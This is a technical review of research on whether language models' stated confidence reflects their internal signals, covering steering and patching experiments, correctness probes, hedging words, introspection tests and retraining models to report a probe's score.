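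The researchers also compared two hypotheses about what stated confidence represents. It could be a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer, or it could come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

### Changing the hidden state

In the steering experiment, the researchers added a vector $v$ to the hidden state:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the average hidden state on 25 high-confidence trials minus the average on 25 low-confidence trials, scaled to 3% of the hidden state's usual length, and $\alpha$ is 2 or 5. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply encode the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the vector at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them.

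Next, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was. On questions Gemma had rated with high confidence, the rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone, at layer 25, recovered 24% of the lost confidence. For example, a confidence that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.05 would rise to only 0.24. Restoring the hidden state at the final colon recovered nearly all the lost confidence in the late layers, as expected, because the colon's last hidden state directly produces the rating.

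The researchers also replaced the hidden state at the line break with its mean over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the model's confidence ratings.

All of these effects could arise if the line break carried the content of the answer rather than any judgement about it. To test this, the researchers swapped hidden states between questions. Gemma's confidence fell when they inserted the line-break state from a low-confidence question and rose when they inserted one from a high-confidence question, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. These shifts exceeded the disruption from swaps between equally confident trials. The line break therefore carries information that pushes confidence up or down. This could be an evaluation of the answer, or something simpler that tends to accompany such an evaluation, such as how familiar the subject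 is.

| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Final colon | Token after the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Restoring after corruption | Partial, peak at layer 25 | Nearly complete, after layer 30 | No effect |
| Averaging out | Partial, peak at layer 25 | Partial, after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swapping between questions | Peak at layer 26 | Later layers | No effect |

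Interventions like these can mislead if they put a model into a state that never occurs naturally. Kumaran and colleagues report that theirs stayed within the natural range, but the stronger steering went slightly outside it. The steered line break had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the original, whereas 95% of pairs of ordinary trials reach at least 0.998. When applied to the next token instead, the same steering changed the hidden state about as much but did not affect the ratings, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain why steering the line break did.

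### The route from answer to report

The researchers traced how the information travels by blocking attention between chosen positions in a shorter prompt, which asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%, mostly when they blocked layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. Information therefore passes from the answer to the line break in the middle layers, and from there to the colon several layers later.

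The route through the line break carries only part of the information. In the original, longer prompt, preventing the colon from reading the line break had no effect, presumably because the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them can relay the signal. Preventing all later positions from reading the line break changed 20% of ratings, while preventing them from reading the answer changed 70%. When only the line break could still read the answer, 40% of ratings changed.

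Kumaran and colleagues regard stored confidence as the dominant route but not the only one. The percentages leave room for doubt about whether it is dominant. Some of the remaining information may pass through the instruction tokens, where Gemma has already processed the request for a rating. The experiments make it unlikely that Gemma computes its confidence at the final colon, but it could still compute some of it on request at earlier positions.

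### More than token probability

The researchers summarised the token probabilities of each answer in six ways, including their average, minimum and variance. Together, the six summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the line break's hidden state at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

They also intervened on the hidden state at the colon just before the answer, which produces the answer's first token. Steering, restoring or averaging out this state did not affect the stated confidence. These changes should have affected it if it were a readout of the process that generates the answer.

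Gemma's average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.75, predicted correct answers slightly better than its confidence ratings did. The ratings weren't very stable either. Gemma had also rated its answers when it first gave them, with the instructions at the start of the prompt, and those ratings had a correlation of only 0.63 with the later ones. The experiments also don't show that the stored signal measures precision. It could be more like the output of a correctness probe.

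The main pattern held on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with a 0–100 scale, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering was weaker there. Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, was a partial exception. Restoring and swapping the line-break state worked, but averaging it out had no effect, probably because the written reasoning held the same information. About 92% of Magistral's ratings were "Almost certain", which also left little variation to explain. Kumaran and colleagues did not test small rewordings of the prompt or instructions to sound confident, and they have not identified the attention heads that carry the signal.

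Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied the final step, where the model writes the number, in two models with 3 billion parameters. They selected wrong answers to which the models had given high confidence, and searched for the components that made high numbers more likely than low ones. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, removed 74% to 79% of this preference for high numbers. The important components were mostly in middle and late layers, which fits a late readout. In the cases used for the search, replacing the wrong answer with the right one lowered the model's confidence, so these high numbers did not come from recognising that the answer was true.

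### First-order and second-order accounts

Neuroscientists similarly debate whether confidence uses the same evidence as the choice. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, distinguish three kinds of model. In a first-order model, one internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence in it. Given two options, a person picks the one the signal favours, so their confidence can't fall below 0.5. They can be unsure, but they can't conclude that they have just made a mistake.

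In a post-decisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the original evidence. If the new evidence strongly favors the other option, confidence in the choice can fall below 0.5.

In a second-order model, the choice depends on one signal, $X_{\text{act}}$, and confidence on another, $X_{\text{conf}}$, which is correlated with the first but not identical. The person doesn't have direct access to $X_{\text{act}}$ when judging confidence, so their own action $a$ is a further clue to the true state $d$:

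$$P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a) \propto p(X_{\text{conf}} \mid d)\,P(a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d)$$

The same calculation would apply to rating someone else's answer. Suppose that the truth is +1 (right) or −1 (left), that both signals have noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that the person has answered "right":

| $X_{\text{conf}}$ | Probability that "right" is correct |
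|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.72 |
| −1 | 0.35 |
| −2 | 0.11 |

When $X_{\text{conf}}$ is 0, it favours neither answer, but confidence is still 0.72 because the person's choice suggests that $X_{\text{act}}$ favoured "right". Unlike post-decisional models, second-order models use the person's own action in this way, and there is some evidence that people do too. In two experiments, *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found that people's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers more efficiently when they could take their own response into account.

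For a language model, the first-order signal would be token probability. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the separate signal at the line break as support for a second-order account. A post-decisional account could also explain it, since the model may simply keep processing the same knowledge after completing the answer. To distinguish the two accounts, an experiment would have to show that the model treats having given an answer as evidence about whether that answer is right.

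### Detecting its own errors

If the line break holds an evaluation of the answer, it should also help a model notice mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions, state its confidence, judge whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

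The researchers argue that a first-order system would have no basis for rejecting its own answer, because the software always picked the most probable token. That argument works for two options but not for open questions, where the best of many possible answers may have a probability of only 20%. Token probability alone is then enough to conclude that the answer is probably wrong.

Better evidence comes from comparing the errors that Gemma caught with those it missed. Among wrong answers, token probability did not predict which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), but the confidence Gemma had stated earlier did (0.74). A probe of Gemma's activations at the line break predicted the rejections best (0.96). The researchers had trained this probe on Gemma's verdicts, so its high score shows that the verdict is largely determined by the time Gemma reaches the line break, before the request to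 check the answer. It does not show that the verdict is right.

The line break also held some information about which errors Gemma could fix. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and roughly a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence and other outputs could not predict which new answers were right, but the probe could to a modest extent (0.61). The probe's figure for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.77.

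The researchers then repeated the corruption experiment. They measured error detection by $d'$, which is zero if a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. Corrupting the answer lowered $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. But averaging out the line break alone had no effect. At some layers, averaging out both the line break and the answer's last token impaired error detection more than averaging out the last token alone, so the two positions seem to hold overlapping copies of the signal.

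Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers supplied than at rejecting its own. Its $d'$ was 2.57 for plausible supplied answers, 5.08 for unrelated ones, and 1.67 for its own. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model's own errors are the wrong answers it is most likely to mistake for correct ones. Still, it suggests that the evaluation works on any answer in the text, whoever wrote it.

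### Deciding whether to answer

Confidence could also affect what a model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this with 1,000 four-option factual questions. GPT-4o first answered every question and got 63.7% right. When it was allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first round, calculated from token probabilities, predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%.

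The researchers then told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. It abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, researchers steered Gemma's hidden states just before it answered. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, a shift in confidence from the "abstain" option to the real answers accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice accounted for 26%.

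The steering result is less decisive than its size suggests. The researchers built the steering vector by comparing trials where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with trials where the preference was weak. Adding this vector could directly make Gemma more likely to answer, without changing any assessment of the answer. A related weakness is that the analysis counts the probability of the "abstain" option as part of confidence, and that probability also largely determines whether the model abstains.

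The result for stated confidence avoids this problem. The researchers asked for the ratings in a separate prompt that gave no option to abstain, yet the ratings helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even after accounting for token probability. The ratings were worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a confidence signal can evidently be related to a model's behaviour without being an accurate guide to the truth.

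### Does this count as introspection?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state. The description must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must be internal, so the model can't have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. A model that says "I am thinking about love" only because researchers have stimulated it to produce the word "love" would fail the last criterion.

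Stated confidence best meets the criterion of causal dependence, which the steering and swapping experiments support, and it is moderately accurate. Internality is a problem because Gemma rated answers supplied as text in the prompt, so it could use only what it could recompute by reading them. The last criterion is also in doubt because the stored signal may represent how well an answer fits a question, rather than a fact about Gemma.

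Lindsey tested the criteria by adding the vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another experiment, closer to the case of confidence, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's reply, and Claude called it an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread beforehand, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that Claude used its earlier hidden states, and not just the text, to judge whether the word was its own. Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable and does not claim to have demonstrated the last criterion directly.

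In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think that models that report injected concepts may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but left its hidden states unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had detected real injections, often reported injections on these trials too. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell an altered prompt from an injection. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) likewise found that models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

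Singh and colleagues also use "second-order" more strictly than Fleming and Daw. They require the model to represent something about its own first-order states, not just to have a partly independent confidence signal. A rule that reported tampering whenever a hidden state became unusually large would detect many injections without such a representation.

Confidence reports may contain information that a model's direct answers lack. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asked eight models whether researchers had altered their internal processing. Qwen2.5-7B's yes-or-no answers were at chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but its stated confidence in those answers distinguished altered trials from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. This is a single modest result from 190 reports, and confidence did better than chance in only one other model.

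*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gives a more practical definition, which requires a model's access to its own states to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues ran a related test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage, partly because the models mostly got the same questions right. They gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but none on mathematics.

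Language models therefore seem to have a little private information about whether they can recall a fact. But the evidence for this comes from probes, and a model's stated confidence might not use this information. Stated confidence could still count as introspection under the lighter definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which gives much less weight to privileged access. Under the stricter definitions, the experiments show that a model can evaluate its answer before anyone asks it to, but not that it does so by examining itself.

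## Whether stated confidence agrees with a model's internal signals

The experiments on Gemma's line break showed that stated confidence depends on something the model has already computed. They did not show how closely stated confidence matches a correctness probe, agreement among sampled answers, or token probability. Several groups have made these comparisons and found a weak match in most models.

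### Separate probes for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. In another, they asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem, and told it not to try.

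The researchers fitted two linear probes to the hidden state at the end of each prompt. An accuracy probe predicted how often the model solved the problem in 50 attempts, and a report probe predicted the numerical confidence it stated. In Qwen2.5-7B, on new questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in how often the model was right, and the report probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

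The weight vectors of the two probes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it.

### Perpendicular directions can carry correlated signals

The angle between the probes is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation across questions is 0.8. Suppose $h_1$ gives the model's accuracy on a question and $h_2$ gives the confidence it will state. The best accuracy probe has weights (1, 0) and the best report probe has weights (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is zero, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.8.

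For any two probes with weights $u$ and $v$, the correlation between their outputs is

$$\frac{u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^{\mathsf T}\Sigma u)(v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma v)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Cosine similarity is the same formula without $\Sigma$. The two agree for every pair of probes only if the hidden states vary equally in all directions, and they don't. In Miao and Ungar's data, 200 directions held more than 96% of the variance. Cosine similarity can also mislead in the other direction. In the two-number example, a probe that computes $0.8h_1 - h_2$ has a cosine of 0.62 with the accuracy probe, but its output is uncorrelated with accuracy.

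A cosine near zero is also to be expected by default, because two random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A useful baseline would be the cosine between two accuracy probes fitted to different halves of the questions, since even those might be far from parallel.

Miao and Ungar raise a version of this objection and ran four further tests, using several directions for each quantity. Two of the tests have the same weakness as the original comparison. One measures the angles between the two sets of directions, which still ignores the covariance. The other deletes the accuracy directions from the hidden states. This left the report probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variance, but in the two-number example, deleting $h_1$ would leave it with all of its explained variance.

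The other tests measure statistical dependence and are much better evidence. When the researchers predicted either quantity from the other's directions alone, they explained at most 5.6% of its variance (a correlation of 0.24). In the two-number example, the same method would explain 64%. The most closely related combinations of the two sets of directions had a correlation of at most 0.40.

So the two signals are probably only weakly related in this model, although the angle doesn't show it. The overlap could be somewhat larger than these tests suggest, because the accuracy directions used in them explained only about 17% to 28% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 55% for the original probe.

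### Rating and solving in one prompt

A third prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average hidden state on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence ones, instead of using probe weights. They computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only gave a rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

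Differences between averages can give a very different cosine from probe weights fitted to the same data. In the two-number example, questions with a high $h_1$ also tend to have a high $h_2$, so the difference between averages points along (1, 0.8) for accuracy and (0.8, 1) for stated confidence:

| Directions compared | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
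| Difference between averages | (1, 0.8) | (0.8, 1) | 0.98 |

The negative value is more worrying than the near-zero one because it suggests that when the model stated high confidence, its hidden state tended to resemble its hidden states on problems it usually got wrong. But a property with a large effect on the hidden state, such as problem length, could dominate both averages, so −0.63 should not be read as a correlation.

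Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the set-up, because the instructions put the rating first and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The cause must be in how the model processes the request.

### Steering the stated number

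To change the stated number directly, the researchers collected ratings of the same question under 11 versions of the prompt. Most versions added a note, for example that the model was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, or that it was a capable problem solver. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75. They averaged these differences over questions to get a steering vector, and added it while the model wrote its rating. The average ratings on mathematics problems changed as follows:

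| Model | Strong negative steering | No steering | Strong positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 45 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 65 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 66 | 93 |

A vector derived from mathematics also shifted ratings on other subjects, though in Qwen it raised the average trivia rating only from 53 to 64. Vectors from the base models also worked on the versions trained to follow instructions.

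Each difference compares a question with itself, so topic and difficulty can't explain the vector. For the same reason, the vector can't capture whatever normally makes a model more confident about easy questions than hard ones. The note was the main difference between the high and low ratings, so the vector may represent an instruction about how confident to sound.

Miao and Ungar then used steering to correct the ratings. For each problem, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success, then chose the steering strength that produces an average rating equal to that estimate. They took the mean of 50 steered ratings as the final rating. Calibration error on mathematics fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

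This is a large improvement, and it confirms that the hidden state contains useful information about accuracy. But the researchers extracted that information and imposed it on the output. An equally good estimate from a different model would have worked just as well, so the result doesn't show that the model's own reporting process could have used the information. (Retraining a model to state its probe's score, as Xi and colleagues do, is another way to connect the two.)

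### An audit of five Qwen models

Ghosh and colleagues set their hypotheses and pass criteria before they saw the results. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems. Each set had 500 questions, for a total of 15,000 answers across the models. Their probe predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning, so it is closer to a measure of precision than a correctness probe is.

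Stated confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with the probe's output. The correlation rose to 0.83 after the researchers recalibrated both signals separately for each model and question set, but this increase is mostly an artefact of the recalibration, which pulls each signal towards the proportion of correct answers in that set. If a model gets 60% right on one set and 10% on another, both recalibrated signals will be higher on the first, even if they are unrelated across the questions within each set.

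Stated confidence also disagreed with itself. The researchers asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a decision to answer or pass. They had required a correlation of at least 0.60 between formats:

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and decision to answer | −0.07 |
| Label and decision to answer | 0.25 |

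The correlations are low partly because the numeric ratings hardly varied. Of the 15,000 ratings, 13,121 were 90 or above, which limits how strongly they can correlate with anything. But this doesn't explain the decisions to pass. A correct answer earned one point, an error lost two and a pass earned nothing, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds. Yet the models passed 27% of the time after stating a confidence of at least 90.

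The labels were more useful than the numbers, and the earlier comparison of resolution used them. But the labels' resolution was only half that of agreement among samples, and the probe's resolution was in between, at 0.052. Stated confidence therefore left out much of the information about accuracy in the model's samples.

On factual questions, the probe usually did no better than a word-based classifier at the earliest layer where it worked. Deeper layers did better, and the best layer beat the classifier in all 11 combinations of model and question set, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. Picking the best of 21 layers somewhat inflates the probe's advantage, but the hidden states probably contain some information about the spread of answers that the wording doesn't reveal.

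### Degraded photographs

In the vision experiments, researchers lowered precision by reducing the contrast of a grating. The closest experiment on language models degraded photographs. Ferdous gave two small models 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels. The photographs were either intact or spoiled by compression, blur, darkness, glare, rotation or low resolution, at three levels of severity. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable number in only one of 15 trial attempts.

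Small models might simply be bad at stating numbers. To find out whether size helps, Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, compared versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters, both compressed to four bits per parameter, and also ran the smaller one uncompressed:

| Version of Qwen2-VL | Accuracy | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, uncompressed | 90% | 0.95 | 0.56 |
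| 2 billion, compressed | 89% | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion, compressed | 94% | 0.98 | 0.69 |

Among the compressed models, the larger one did better on both measures, but its advantage was greater on token probability. The gap between the two measures was therefore 0.29 for the larger model, compared with 0.19 for the smaller one. Compression barely affected the smaller model's accuracy but made its token probability much less informative. It also made the model omit the confidence rating in about a third of its replies.

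Ferdous set a threshold on token probability at which the 7-billion-parameter model would give an answer for 90% of the intact photographs. With the same threshold, the model answered for only 39% of the darkest ones, and got all of those right. Its token probability therefore fell as the image deteriorated, as precision should. Its stated confidence was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones at every level of darkness, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.56.

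These figures are as rough as those of the first study, since most conditions again produced few errors. On the darkest images, the uncompressed small model scored 22% in the first study and 60% in the second. The second study gave credit for replies that contained only the name of the food, which may explain some of the difference. If the first study marked some correct replies as errors, its finding that token probability also fails on dark images is less certain. Neither study examined hidden states, so the results show only that one output of the model responds to image quality much better than another.

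### Hedging words

Chatbot users see "I think" or "probably" more often than a percentage. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested such hedges in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence a model wrote, they sampled more responses to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They call this share the model's internal confidence in the sentence, although, like semantic entropy, it is calculated from outputs.

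They did not require the models to use hedges as people do. A model might write "perhaps" whenever it is nearly sure, and the word would still be informative to a reader who had learned that habit. Human usage would be a loose standard anyway. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty (2025)* cites studies in which the probabilities people meant or understood by "possible" ranged from 17% to 89%.

Liu and Cohan calculated the average internal confidence that went with each hedge and checked how well it predicted internal confidence in new sentences containing that hedge. They also measured the spread between hedges, as the standard deviation of these averages divided by their mean:

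| Model | Error on the same task | Error on other tasks | Spread between hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

GPT-5's hedges were fairly consistent within a task, but the same hedge could correspond to quite different internal confidence on another task. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, but errors are bound to be small if every hedge corresponds to nearly the same internal confidence. If that confidence averaged 0.8 across its hedges, a spread of 0.08 would mean a standard deviation of only 0.06 between them.

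Most models' hedges kept a similar order from task to task, with a rank correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.83 for GPT-5, but only 0.32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the categories. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether these models hedge than from which hedge they use.

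The degree of doubt in a model's wording seems to have a simple internal representation. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a single direction in the hidden states of three models that made answers sound more doubtful when added and less doubtful when subtracted. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that strengthening 20 internal features in Qwen3-4B also made its wording less certain. Strengthening them further increased the effect for improbable events but not for probable ones, so the features' effect depends on the content.

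In tests by Ji and colleagues, expressed doubt was only moderately correlated with semantic entropy. The average correlation was 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.28 for Mistral-7B, and individual values ranged from 0.05 to 0.59 across three sets of factual questions. Some of the mismatch probably comes from how semantic entropy is calculated. If every sampled answer is "I don't know", the answers all have the same meaning, so semantic entropy is zero even though the wording expresses maximum doubt. The lowest correlation, 0.05, came from a set on which Llama declined to answer 43% of the questions.

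### Models whose stated confidence is informative

Stated confidence is not always so poor. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events from retrieved articles. They compared the probability it stated with a correctness probe, and did the same for two general-purpose models that had no forecasting training from them:

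| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The forecaster's stated probability separated right predictions from wrong ones as well as the probe did. Its only flaw was that it was too high, which rescaling could fix. Predictions stated at 93% came true 70% of the time. The GLM models resemble the more common pattern, in which the probe also separates right from wrong better than stated confidence does. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models (2026)* likewise found that probes beat stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 AUROC on factual recall and logical reasoning.

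Two signals can have equal AUROCs and still go wrong on different questions. Sarfati and colleagues have better evidence of agreement. They removed a news article from the forecaster's prompt, or added a misleading one, and measured how the stated probability and a probe's output changed. Across 1,792 such changes, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the directions matched 84% of the time. Each comparison involved the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the match.

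The task may make agreement unusually easy. The forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and on only about 30% when they did not. The probe and the stated probability could both depend on whether the articles contain an obvious candidate. That would still be a sensible basis for confidence, but most factual questions are asked without articles.

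### How a signal can drive the report and still be a poor guide

These results conflict much less than they first appear to with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a stored signal drives Gemma's confidence ratings, because the models had different tasks. Gemma 3 27B rated an answer already in the text, and the stored signal sat just after that answer. Miao and Ungar's smaller models rated their chance of solving a problem before attempting it. They had no answer to evaluate, so the experiment can't show whether such a signal exists or what it contains.

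The methods also test different things. Swapping hidden states between questions in Gemma tested whether those states affect the confidence rating, while an accuracy probe tests whether they predict correct answers. A signal can affect the rating without predicting accuracy, just as a person's mood might raise their confidence without making them more accurate.

Differences between studies can't be the whole explanation, because the same model gives very different results on different questions. Gemma's ratings after answering had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia, but only 0.53 on difficult multiple-choice questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which used the same ten-step scale. A stored signal could drive the ratings on both tasks but separate right answers from wrong ones only on the easier task.

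In the same paper, linear probes on Gemma's hidden state just before it answered these multiple-choice questions explained 39% of the variance in the confidence it later stated and 58% of the variance in its token probability. The two were largely separate, since the hidden state explained a further 27% of the variance in stated confidence after accounting for token probability. But a probe trained to predict whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of only 0.59.

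In this case, the hidden state held plenty of information about stated confidence but very little about correctness, at least in a form that a linear probe could extract. This doesn't fit the idea that the model's internal signals track its errors accurately but its stated confidence fails to reflect them. Miao and Ungar's account fits better for mathematics problems, where difficulty varies widely and hidden states predict success fairly well.

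The most likely explanation is therefore that the stored signal is real and its link to correctness depends on the model and the questions. An imperfect probe or a small number of sampled answers could also hide part of this link.

### Large closed models

Some problems of small models may not carry over to larger ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence (2026)* reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. It also reports that behavioural tests found uninformative stated confidence in seven frontier models.

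For closed models, outside researchers can compare only outputs. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* includes one closed model, GPT-4o, alongside three with public weights:

| Model | Correlation of stated confidence with token probability | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
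| DeepSeek 671B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek has about 25 times as many parameters as Gemma but did only slightly better, so size alone evidently does not close the gap between stated confidence and token probability. The hedging results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more recent, but they concern wording, and internal confidence was measured by repeated sampling.

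None of these studies fitted a probe to the hidden states of a closed model, so it is unknown whether the largest closed models contain a correctness signal that their stated confidence leaves out. Only their developers, or outsiders they give access to, can find out.

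## Using internal signals to correct or check stated confidence

When a probe predicts whether a model's answers are correct better than the model's stated confidence does, a developer can use the probe to steer the stated number, as Miao and Ungar did. But this requires access to the hidden states every time the model answers. The developer could instead retrain the model to state a more accurate number without the probe, or leave the model unchanged and use the probe to detect misleading statements of confidence.

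### Teaching a model to state its probe's score

Xi and colleagues retrained models on the models' own answers, but replaced the stated confidence with a probe's score. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they sampled 20 responses from Qwen3-14B. Each response contained written reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. A correctness probe then scored each answer using the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer.

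The researchers overwrote the stated confidence with this score, both at the end of the response and wherever the reasoning mentioned a number. They changed nothing else. For example, Qwen had named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York 66%, so the training example became "York, 66". Another language model checked whether the wording of each response still suited its new number, and the researchers discarded responses that didn't fit. They then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length, on 10,000 of the remaining responses. They did the same with Ministral-3-8B:

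| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trivia | 0.178 | 0.024 | 0.825 | 0.928 |
| Qwen, three other factual sets | 0.542 | 0.113 | 0.715 | 0.783 |
| Ministral, trivia | 0.247 | 0.029 | 0.669 | 0.887 |
| Ministral, three other factual sets | 0.634 | 0.140 | 0.636 | 0.783 |

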